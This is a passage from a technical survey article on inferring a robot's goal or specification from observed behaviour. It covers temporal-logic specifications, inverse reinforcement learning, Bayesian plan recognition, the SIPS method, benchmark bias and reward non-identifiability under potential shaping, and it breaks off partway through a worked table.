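# Inferring a robot's goal or specification from its actions

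## What it means to infer a specification from actions

To infer a robot's goal from its actions, an observer takes a record of where the robot went and what it did, and looks for the objective that produced it. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, economics and cognitive science all study versions of this problem, and they write the objective as a target state, a numerical reward, a logical formula or a program. Here, *specification* means any statement of what behaviour is for, including all of these forms. Many specifications usually fit the same record, so the observer has to add assumptions, run further tests or look inside the robot to choose between them.

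### One trace, four specifications

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid world that shows the difficulty. Some tiles are lava, some are water, some dry a wet robot and some are chargers. The robot moves one tile at a time, north, south, east or west. In one run through a simplified version of that world, the robot leaves its start along a corridor, crosses a water tile and comes to a junction. It steps north onto a drying tile, continues over three plain tiles and stops at the charger. It never touches the lava elsewhere on the grid.

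An observer who sees only this run could propose any of the following:

- Reach the charger.
- Reach the charger without touching lava.
- Never recharge while wet.
- Visit the drying tile.

The run satisfies all four, but they require very different things. A robot that drives through lava to the charger satisfies the first and fails the second. The third only restricts the robot and gives it nothing to achieve, so a robot that never leaves its start satisfies it.

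A *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. Here, that is the robot's tile and whether it is wet. An *action* is a move. A *trace*, also called a trajectory or demonstration, is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One trace shows the policy only in the states the robot visited.

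A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model made of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The agent's usual objective, as given in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

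A reward of this kind depends only on the current step, so it cannot express "never recharge while wet" if the state records only the robot's tile. Wet and dry arrivals at the charger would get the same reward. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the task needs two bits of memory. One stores whether the robot is wet now, and the other stores whether it has ever recharged while wet, because drying off afterwards does not undo the violation.

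### Writing requirements over time

The reward function is one way to write a specification. Another is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time. Its advantage over a bare goal state, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, is that a goal state leaves out whatever the robot must do or avoid on the way. LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on lava", and adds temporal operators. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, uses a version for traces that end, which suits a robot that stops at a charger:

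- "Always", written □ or G: □φ holds if φ is true at every step of the trace.
- "Eventually", written ◇ or F: ◇φ holds if φ is true at some step before the trace ends.
- "Until", written U: φ U ψ holds if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it.

With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the first specification in the grid world is ◇charger and the second is ◇charger ∧ □¬lava. The fourth is ◇dryer, where "dryer" means that the robot is on the drying tile. The third is □¬(charger ∧ wet) if the state includes the wetness bit. Without that bit, an observer might try □(water → (¬charger U dryer)), which means that after any contact with water, the robot must not charge until it has reached the drying tile. This is slightly too strong because "until" requires the robot to reach the drying tile eventually, so a robot that gets wet and never reaches the tile would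 fail even if it never recharges.

A small change in a formula can change what it requires. □¬lava means that the robot is never on lava, whereas ¬□lava means only that it is off lava at least once. The two are easy to confuse. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) puts the "not" outside the "always" in a clause meant to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, so a robot could satisfy the clause by leaving the floor for a moment.

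All of these formulas are *Boolean specifications*, which sort whole traces into successes and failures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accordingly define a specification as the set of traces that count as successes.

### The forward problem and its inverse

The forward problem is to produce behaviour from a specification. An engineer writes down a formula or a reward function, and a planner or a learning algorithm produces actions that satisfy the formula or earn a high reward. Tumova and colleagues' tutorial covers this problem. To predict what an agent will do, an observer needs both the specification and a *behaviour model*, the assumed link from a specification to actions. The simplest behaviour model is that the agent makes no mistakes.

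The inverse problem is to infer the specification from the actions. Every method for solving it needs a hypothesis class, a behaviour model, and a prior or some other tie-breaking rule.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate specifications that the method may return. It has to be limited because observing successful runs eliminates candidates too slowly to narrow the choice to one. The run in the grid world has seven moves, and with four directions there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves. If moves always succeed, each sequence gives one trace, so there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ different sets of traces, each of which is a possible Boolean specification. Exactly half of these sets contain the trace that the robot produced, so observing one successful run removes half of the specifications. Each different successful run after that halves what remains. Restricting the class to short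 formulas, or to goals that consist of a single tile, rules out most specifications before any data arrive, but the method can then never return a specification outside the class.

Skalse and Abate name three standard behaviour models in work on reward functions. Under *optimality*, the agent takes only actions with the highest achievable expected return. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

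P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β sets how closely the agent's choices follow these Q-values. When β is near zero, the agent picks almost at random, and as β grows, its choices approach optimality.

In the grid world, a wet robot is at the junction. The charger is three moves away to the east, or five by way of the drying tile, which is one step north. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, there is no discounting, and the only first steps compared are east and north. One possible reward function gives 10 for reaching the charger, wet or dry. A step east is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, and a step north is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Another possible reward function gives the 10 only if the robot is dry. A step north is still worth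 5, but a step east is worth only 3 because the robot must come back for the drying tile.

| Candidate reward | Value of east | Value of north | Probability of north (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the charger, wet or dry | 7 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 at the charger, only if dry | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |

The robot went north, an action about 7.4 times as probable under the second reward as under the first. The rest of the run is equally probable under both, so all the evidence comes from this step. The strength of that evidence depends on the behaviour model. At β = 0.1, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the step is nearly uninformative. If the robot is assumed to always act optimally, the step rules out the first reward.

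A *prior* is how plausible each candidate was before the observation. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the actions under that candidate. If the observer had thought the simpler reward ten times as likely as the "only if dry" reward, the "only if dry" reward would have a probability of about 42% even after the step north. A second, independent run with the same detour would raise that to about 85%.

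People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed sixteen adults animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse always ran first to an unmarked point in the middle of the box. After one run, the observers still expected it to take the direct route from a new starting place. With each further run, they grew more confident that it would go through the unmarked point. The paper's model has a prior that favours simple goals, but repeated observations can overcome it. The study examined how people explain a cartoon mouse's behaviour, and leaves open whether their explanations of a robot would be right.

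Other methods break ties without an explicit prior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) prefers the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a rule that picks the reward whose policy is the most random among those that match the demonstrations on chosen features. Both rules make an answer computable, but neither provides evidence that the agent had that reward.

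### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the informal version of the method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. A person who knows the program can follow its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance, or could in principle trace the electricity through the circuits, which he calls the physical stance. Dennett thought both were hopeless in practice against the best chess computers of the day. An opponent does better to take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming the machine has goals and information and working out its most rational move. On Dennett's view, the calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has desires, and the choice of stance is "pragmatic". An opponent, a designer and a repairman can each take a different stance toward the same computer.

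Ng and Russell (2000) gave the idea its standard mathematical form as *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour in an MDP. They intended it for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is maximising. They also identified the central obstacle, which is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

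Cognitive scientists developed a closely related idea. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare inferring a goal from actions to vision. Vision recovers a scene from an image, which reverses what computer graphics does. In the same way, *inverse planning* reverses planning by finding the goal that would make a planner produce the observed actions. Baker et al. call this inverse problem ill-posed and argue that solving it takes strong prior knowledge about the kinds of goals agents have.

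Economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices before IRL had a name. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields converged on much the same formulas. In the economists' models, a person's choices may be perfect and still look noisy, because the analyst sees only part of what the person sees. A robot's actions would look noisy for the same reason if it had a sensor the observer did not know about.

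### Three aims

How much an observer needs to learn depends on how it will use the result. Predicting the next action in a familiar scene requires the least. With enough traces, the observer can count how often the robot turns north at a junction and predict from that, without inferring a goal. If the observer does use a reward function for prediction, the function can be wrong as long as it yields the right behaviour, a point Skalse and Abate make about imitation.

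Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe object to models that learn only policies because such models give no guidance once an agent has to adapt to a new environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of driving across a city as fast as possible. A robot that learns which features made the expert's routes good can look for them on other roads, whereas copied turns apply only to the original route. Even predicting what an agent will do in a new environment is harder than it looks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes what an AI agent might do after its environment shifts as a set of possible actions, when the observer does not know the agent's internal model of the world.

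Reproducing the task elsewhere therefore needs a specification that stays correct in the new place. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that a learned reward can fail to do so. They removed the water and drying tiles from their grid and ran a standard IRL method on demonstrations of "recharge while avoiding lava". On this grid, the best path under the learned reward avoided lava and reached a charger. When they removed one charger, the best path under the same reward ran through lava. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard behaviour model can guarantee safe transfer of this sort, even with perfect data. A formula containing □¬lava would have excluded the path through lava, but only if the inference had picked that formula. A run that supports ◇charger ∧ □¬lava supports ◇charger just as well, and ◇charger alone permits lava.

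Identifying the agent's actual goal takes the most information. The robot may visit the drying tile because it must be dry to recharge, or because the tile is a fixed stop on its round. If water always lies in the way, both explanations predict the same runs. A scene without water would distinguish them. Other differences can't be observed in any scene. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are optimal.

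Philosophers and engineers may differ on whether predicting a robot's behaviour is enough. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's later summary, counts anything whose behaviour the stance predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On that view, if two descriptions of a robot's goal predict its behaviour equally well everywhere, it is hard to see what further fact could make one of them the real goal. But an engineer who has to stop the robot from visiting the drying tile needs to know which part of the program or network sends it there, and a description can predict every run without showing that.

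### When the observed agent is a robot

Many of these methods assume that a person is showing a robot what to do. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' model, for instance, assumes a teacher who is trying to demonstrate the task and succeeds at least as often as someone moving at random. A robot at work is not trying to teach anyone. The usual explanation of mistakes also assumes a human. Gleave and Toyer defend the entropy bonus partly because people often fail to choose the best action, and the model can treat their lapses as random. A robot's errors may come from a miscalibrated sensor or a gap in its training, and it may repeat them exactly every time. The mathematics of inference still applies to robots, but the behaviour model needs a new justification.

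In exchange, the observer of a robot can run experiments that would be impractical or impossible with a person, for example by restarting it from the same state hundreds of times. This reveals how much its choices vary, which an observer of a single human demonstration has to guess. But if the controller is deterministic, a second run from the same start will contain the same detour whatever the reason for it. The runs are then not independent evidence, so the increase from 42% to 85% in the calculation above would be a mistake.

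New scenes are more informative than repeats. The observer can take away the water, put a second charger beyond the lava or start the robot already dry, and these changes are easy to make in a simulator. A human demonstrator can face new scenes too, but remembers the earlier ones, gets tired and may guess what the experimenter wants to learn. A robot can be reset between scenes if the observer controls it, but someone watching another company's delivery robot in the street can only observe what it does.

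The observer may also be able to inspect the robot's internals. Some robots run a program in which an engineer wrote down the goal, and reading it may reveal the goal faster than inferring it from actions. A trained neural network has no such written goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises research that looks for information about the environment in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. Researchers train a second model to predict a feature, such as an object's position, from the activations. They then alter the activations and check whether the agent acts as if the object had moved. In the grid world, the same procedure could test whether a network represents whether the robot is wet. Finding such a signal would favour explanations in which wetness matters to the robot's choices, though a network might represent wetness only because wet wheels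 slip.

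## Inferring a goal by inverting a planner

An observer who cannot look inside a robot can still put a planner in its place. Given the robot's map, the planner will choose one route if the goal is the charger and usually a different one if the goal is a loading bay. The observer then compares these routes with what the robot did. Bayesian inverse planning does this in five steps:

1. List the candidate goals. The list is the hypothesis class.
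2. Run a planner for each candidate, from the state where the robot started.
3. Use a behaviour model to calculate how probable the observed actions would be if the robot had that goal.
4. Multiply the result by the goal's prior probability.
5. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

By Bayes' rule, P(G | O) is proportional to P(O | G) × P(G), where G is a candidate goal and O is the observed actions.

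Methods differ mainly in the third step. Baker and colleagues compute the value of every action in every state, separately for each goal, and assume the agent is close to Boltzmann-rational. This works in a small maze, but a warehouse with hundreds of movable boxes has far too many states. Researchers in automated planning found a way to use only two numbers per goal instead.

### Plans with and without the observed actions

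*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) begins with a strict test, which a goal passes only if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. In the paper's example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Both moves lie on a shortest route to I and on a shortest route to K, but no shortest route to C includes them. The test therefore rules out C but doesn't distinguish between I and K.

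This test assumes that the agent never wastes a step. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner gave an example where it fails in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. A simulated walker crosses a grid with six possible goals and reaches one of them, E, by a wandering path. The path fits no shortest route to any of the six, so the test rejects them all, including E.

Their second method compares costs instead. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observations, with cost c(G, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(G, ¬O). The difference, Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O), sets the odds of seeing the observations:

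P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

This is the same as P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where β again sets how strongly the agent favours the more efficient option. An ordinary planner can find both plans. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem that switches on once the observed actions have all happened in order. They then run the planner twice, once to reach the goal with the marker on and once with it off.

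Suppose a delivery robot may be going to room A, B or C, and an observer sees it enter the east corridor. Rooms A and C face each other at the far end. Reaching either one costs 6 through the corridor and 8 by a detour. For room B, the corridor route costs 8 and the other route costs 6. With β = 1 and equal priors, the method gives these results:

| Goal | Cost through corridor | Cost by another route | Δ | Probability of entering corridor | Final probability |
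|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| C | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The observation makes B unlikely but doesn't distinguish A from C. If C usually receives nine deliveries for every one to A, the observer should still think C is nine times as likely as A, because the ratio comes entirely from the prior. Only a later action, such as the turn into one of the rooms, can change it. If the robot's choices are noisier, the observation is weaker evidence against B, whose probability rises to 0.29 at β = 0.1.

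The final division can also hide the fact that the right goal is missing from the list. If the robot is going to a charger in the same corridor and the charger is not on the list, A and C still come out at 0.47 each. An observer can sometimes detect the problem from the probabilities before the division. If every candidate makes the observed actions improbable, the right goal may be missing. That check would fail here, because A and C both explain the observed actions well.

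Ramírez and Geffner compare the observed route with a plan that avoids it, because comparing it with the best plan overall can fail to distinguish between goals. In their example, an agent's first move is straight up. Goal M lies directly above it, and goals L and R lie above it to the left and right. Moving up first is part of a shortest route to all three, so a comparison with the best plan would leave them tied. But starting sideways would have added two steps to the route to M and none to the routes to L and R. With β = 1, the formula gives M a probability of about 0.47 and L and R about 0.27 each.

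The method has a weakness on open ground, where many routes are equally good. It compares only the best plan that contains the observations with the best plan that doesn't, without counting how many of each there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and one contains the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of 50%, whereas counting the plans would give 25%.

Unlike the strict test, this method can rank the wandering walker's possible goals. After six steps, the walker's path would be about 3.2 units longer than the best alternative if its goal were A, but only about 0.8 longer if its goal were C. With β = 1, the walk so far is about 7.5 times as probable under C as under A. After eleven steps, only E remains likely.

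Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on six kinds of planning problem. They generated plans for a hidden goal, revealed between 10% and 100% of the actions, and checked whether the method ranked that goal first. In one test, the hidden goal was to spell one of 20 words with blocks. With 10% of the actions visible and exact costs, the true word was always among the top-ranked goals, but on average six words tied for first. With every action visible, the average fell to 1.13.

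The observed behavior here consisted of computer-generated plans. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent being human, so it also applies to a robot if the observer correctly models what the robot is trying to minimize. For example, a robot that avoids carpet because its wheels slip will take detours that look pointless to an observer who counts only distance.

### How people judge goals in a maze

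Baker and colleagues studied whether human judgements about goals follow the same calculation as inverse planning, and what kinds of goals people consider. Participants watched a dot move through simple mazes and were told it was an intelligent alien.

In the first experiment, sixteen people watched an animation of an alien moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, sixteen people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

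The researchers compared the ratings with four models. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal and any detour is noise. In the second, the agent may switch to another goal after any step. The third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the agent's last step moved towards. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

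| Model | Goal during the path | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so most of those trials provide little evidence about whether people invert a planner. The informative trials used mazes with a gap in the wall. Sometimes the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, then took steps that pointed equally towards A and B. People rated A about twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have used the gap. Under the rule of thumb, the two were nearly equally likely, since it uses only the last step.

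Explaining the third experiment required a model with subgoals. As with the cartoon mouse, people grew more confident that an alien would make a detour each time they saw it do so from a new starting place, and larger detours convinced them more. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The changing-goals model treats each detour as a change of goal, so seeing one doesn't lead it to predict another at the same place. An observer whose hypothesis class has no subgoals will never infer "visit the drying tile, then go to the charger", however often the robot does it.

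High correlations show that a model's inferences match people's, which may be wrong about the agent. In one of the gap mazes, the alien walks around the wall and then turns toward B. People at first thought B unlikely and changed their minds after the turn, and under the best model the path was explained by a switch of goal. But the researchers had chosen B as the destination from the start and sent the alien the long way round. A robot whose goal was always B would take the same path if its map lacked the gap.

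Allowing for a change of goal does matter when early actions are misleading. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) describes an agent that sets off in one direction and then starts to loop back towards a goal, G1. The cost-difference formula ranks two other goals first and leaves G1 level with a fourth, although the latest moves favour G1. The formula reduces the whole path to two costs per goal, so it cannot give recent steps more weight. Duhamel and colleagues instead calculate how much each step reduces the remaining cost to each goal, and train a neural network to weigh the steps. Training requires traces whose goals are known, which an observer of an unfamiliar robot may not have.

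### When the plan fails

An agent can also go wrong because it stopped planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated agent trying to reach a blue gem in a maze of locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then never reach the gem.

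In this case, the cost-difference method wrongly eliminates the true goal as soon as the agent makes the fatal mistake. No plan can then both contain the agent's actions and reach the blue gem, so the cost of such a plan is infinite and the formula gives the actions a probability of zero.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues change the behaviour model. Their agent plans a little, acts on the partial plan and then plans again:

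1. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it may examine.
2. It searches for a route to its goal, usually but not always examining the most promising state next.
3. When the search ends, it adopts the plan to the last state it selected, even if that state is short of the goal.
4. It follows this plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then starts again.

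Under this model, the agent is quite likely to use the key too early, because a short search finds the nearby door but misses the problem behind it. The mistake is evidence that the agent's goal is the blue gem, since an agent after another gem would have had little reason to open that door.

The inference method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), runs many copies of this simulated agent, each with a guessed goal and partial plan. With each new observation, SIPS gives more weight to the copies that predicted it. It periodically drops the poor guesses and duplicates the good ones, and it can bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again. A copy plans further only when its current plan runs out, so SIPS never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

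Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which calculates a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal and uses it in Bayes' rule. Calculating the policy requires estimating the value of many states, so they tried two versions. The standard version sampled states at random. The "oracle" version was given the full traces in advance and concentrated on the states in them, which would be impossible when watching an agent live. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three quarters of the trace.

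| Problem | Goals | SIPS | Standard Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53, then 0.67 | 0.33, then 0.92 | 0.42, then 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.33, then 0.33 | 0.44, then 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.78, then 0.91 | 0.42, then 0.56 | 0.73, then 0.96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 0.65, then 0.87 | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0.94, then 1.00 |

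Standard Bayesian IRL scored no better than chance on the gem and intrusion problems because its value estimates had not converged. On the small taxi problem, where they did converge, it beat SIPS late in the trace. The oracle also beat SIPS late in the trace on all four problems. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore its ability to run on large problems. On the gem problem, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for standard Bayesian IRL.

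SIPS was closer than the oracle to human judgement in a small pilot study. Eight people inferred goals from ten traces, six of them inefficient or failed. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the oracle. One reason is that the action noise in Bayesian IRL makes it fairly probable that an agent will undo its last move. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, Bayesian IRL treated the reversal largely as noise, while people and SIPS treated it as evidence of a new plan.

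The inefficient traces in the main comparison came from the same plan-and-replan model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, which favoured SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested SIPS on other agents. On plans made by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on the gem problem and 73% on the block problem, after three quarters of the trace. But when the simulated block-stacker used a cruder estimate of its distance from the goal, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such an agent behaves more erratically. Many robots plan a short way ahead and then replan, so the model suits them. The observer still needs to know roughly how the robot searches. Inferring the planning method or the robot's beliefs along with the goal is harder.

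### Moving an obstacle

So far, the observer has had to choose between whole goals, but often the goal is fairly clear and the observer only has to work out whether one particular action was part of it. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a mock-up kitchen in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*. A person moves a cracker box into the storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have put it there because it was in the way of the bowl and storage was convenient.

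The list of actions is the same in both cases, so Huang and colleagues look at the path of the box. They compare how efficiently the path achieves each of two aims, "in storage" and "out of the way". The probability of the path under an aim is proportional to

exp(−(cost of the actual path + cheapest remaining cost to the aim)) / exp(−(cheapest cost to the aim from the start))

If the person has already achieved the aim, the remaining cost is zero and the formula penalises only the extra distance. Suppose the person carried the box 4 units. If 1 unit would have cleared the bowl's route and the shortest path into storage was 3.8 units, the path scores exp(−3) = 0.05 for "out of the way" and exp(−0.2) = 0.82 for "in storage". With equal priors, the second aim is about 16 times as likely. Suppose instead that the box had to move only 3 units to reach storage but 3.9 to clear the bowl's route.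 The scores are then 0.90 for "out of the way" and 0.37 for "in storage", so the person was probably just making room.

The method first outlines the space that the bowl later moved through. A randomised path search then looks for the shortest path that gets the box clear of that space, and so "out of the way". The observer therefore can't tell whether the box was being moved out of the way until after seeing the bowl move.

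Huang and colleagues recorded 96 videos of people cooking, four for each of 24 tasks. An object always blocked one of the steps, and the true goal only sometimes included a new place for that object. Their method recovered the exact goal 47% of the time, but only 29% when it couldn't explain a move as getting an object out of the way. The best existing method recovered it 26% of the time. Treating everything true in the final scene as part of the goal never gave the exact answer.

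A robot arm then acted on one of the inferred goals in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a sugar box that was in the way while cooking tinned meat. The robot cooked the meat without moving its sugar box, because that box was not in the way.

The observed agents were people, and Huang and colleagues assume that a demonstrator moves in a way that makes the goal clear. A robot at work has no reason to do this. If its motion planner tends to return roundabout paths, it may carry a box further than necessary, and an observer using the formula would take the extra distance as evidence that the robot's goal is to put the box in storage. The observer could check for this by watching how directly the robot moves objects when nothing is in the way.

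### The cost of planning for every goal

All of this requires solving planning problems, which can be very hard. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, notes that classical planning, in which the starting state is known and each action's effect is certain, is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Algorithms guaranteed to find a plan if one exists can take time exponential in the number of variables. If the observer fixes a maximum plan length in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case.

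The cost-difference method solves two such problems for each goal, so 20 candidates require 40 runs of the planner. In Ramírez and Geffner's block-spelling test, a planner that guaranteed lowest-cost plans took 20 to 35 minutes on average for each inference. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but its cost estimates were less reliable. With 30% of the actions visible, the true word was among its top-ranked goals only half the time, compared with every time for the slower planner. These times come from a 2010 computer, but faster hardware does not remove the exponential growth in planning time. The number of candidate goals can also grow exponentially. Ten facts can be combined into 1,023 different goals, and goals written as open-ended programs are too numerous to list.

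Several methods save time by estimating the costs. On a fixed map, the observer can compute the distances to each goal once and store them. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) ignores the order of the actions. It calculates the minimum number of times each action must occur, given the goal and the observations, and adds up the costs. These actions may not form a workable plan, but their total cost is never higher than that of the lowest-cost real plan that fits the goal and the observations. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds this total without searching through sequences of actions. The estimate can still mislead the observer if it is much too low for one goal and nearly right for another.

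Another shortcut uses landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. A method can count how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has already reached and favour the goals closest to completion.

### Test sets built with one planner

Researchers have compared most of these methods on the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published, or on later sets derived from them. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that planners of one broad type generated the observed actions in these sets, and that each goal usually comes with a single plan. A method may do well because it suits the kind of plans those planners tend to produce, and then do worse on a robot that reaches the same goal differently.

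Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner to generate five different plans for each goal. They then hid some of the actions and tested whether a well-regarded landmark method could identify the goal from the rest. In one example, the goal was a tower of four blocks and half the actions were hidden. The method identified the tower from only one of the five plans.

The score for the whole set was the share of the method's chosen goals that were correct, with credit given only if the method was right on enough of the five plans. With 10% of the actions visible, the score was 57% when one correct answer out of five was enough and 13% when all five had to be correct. With half the actions visible, the corresponding scores were 90% and 54%.

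Part of this drop would occur even without planner bias, because a method that is right 90% of the time, independently on each plan, gets all five right only 59% of the time. Still, the results show that the answer often depends on which plan the agent used, and a score from one plan per goal conceals this. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested only one method, so the effect on the cost-difference method and SIPS is unknown. For the landmark method, the problem nearly disappeared when no actions were hidden, with a score of 95% when one correct answer was required and 93% when five were. An unfamiliar planner is therefore a much smaller problem for an observer who can record a robot's whole run than for one who sees only parts of it.

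## Why different reward functions produce the same behaviour

Even a complete record of a robot's behaviour does not show which reward function the robot is maximising. Suppose an observer has restarted the robot in every state often enough to know the exact probability of each action. The observer also knows how the world responds to each action, the discount factor and the behaviour model. Many reward functions would still fit, and even unlimited data would not narrow them down to one. This is called *partial identifiability*. An observer who is unsure how the robot plans faces further ambiguity.

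### Zero, rescaled and shifted rewards

The simplest alternative is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns zero, so whatever the robot does is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged, but it changes how often a noisy agent chooses each action. In the earlier example of a wet robot at a junction, one candidate reward made east worth 7 and north worth 5, and with β = 1 the robot went north 12% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises these values to 14 and 10 and lowers the probability of north to about 2%, but halving β at the same time restores the 12%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore fixes the noise level by convention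 and measures rewards relative to it.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour is best. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that this is harmless only if something fixes or controls the length of a run. Suppose a robot loses 1 per move and gains 10 at the charger, where the run ends, with no discounting. If the observer adds 2 to the reward for every move, the robot gains 1 per move, so its best policy is to wander forever.

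Two rewards can also explain the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which could be because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping* is a general recipe for producing such alternatives. The observer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. If the task has terminal states, where a run ends, Φ must be zero there. The new reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ is

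R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the extra terms along a trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discounts each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

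The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of consecutive brackets. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero because γⁿ does. If the run ends in a terminal state, the first term is zero because Φ is zero there. Either way, the total return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

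Consider a line of three states, s0, s1 and s2. The robot can move one state along the line or wait. It gets a reward of 1 for entering s2, which is terminal, and nothing otherwise. Let γ = 0.9 and let Φ be 0, 5 and 0 in the three states.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
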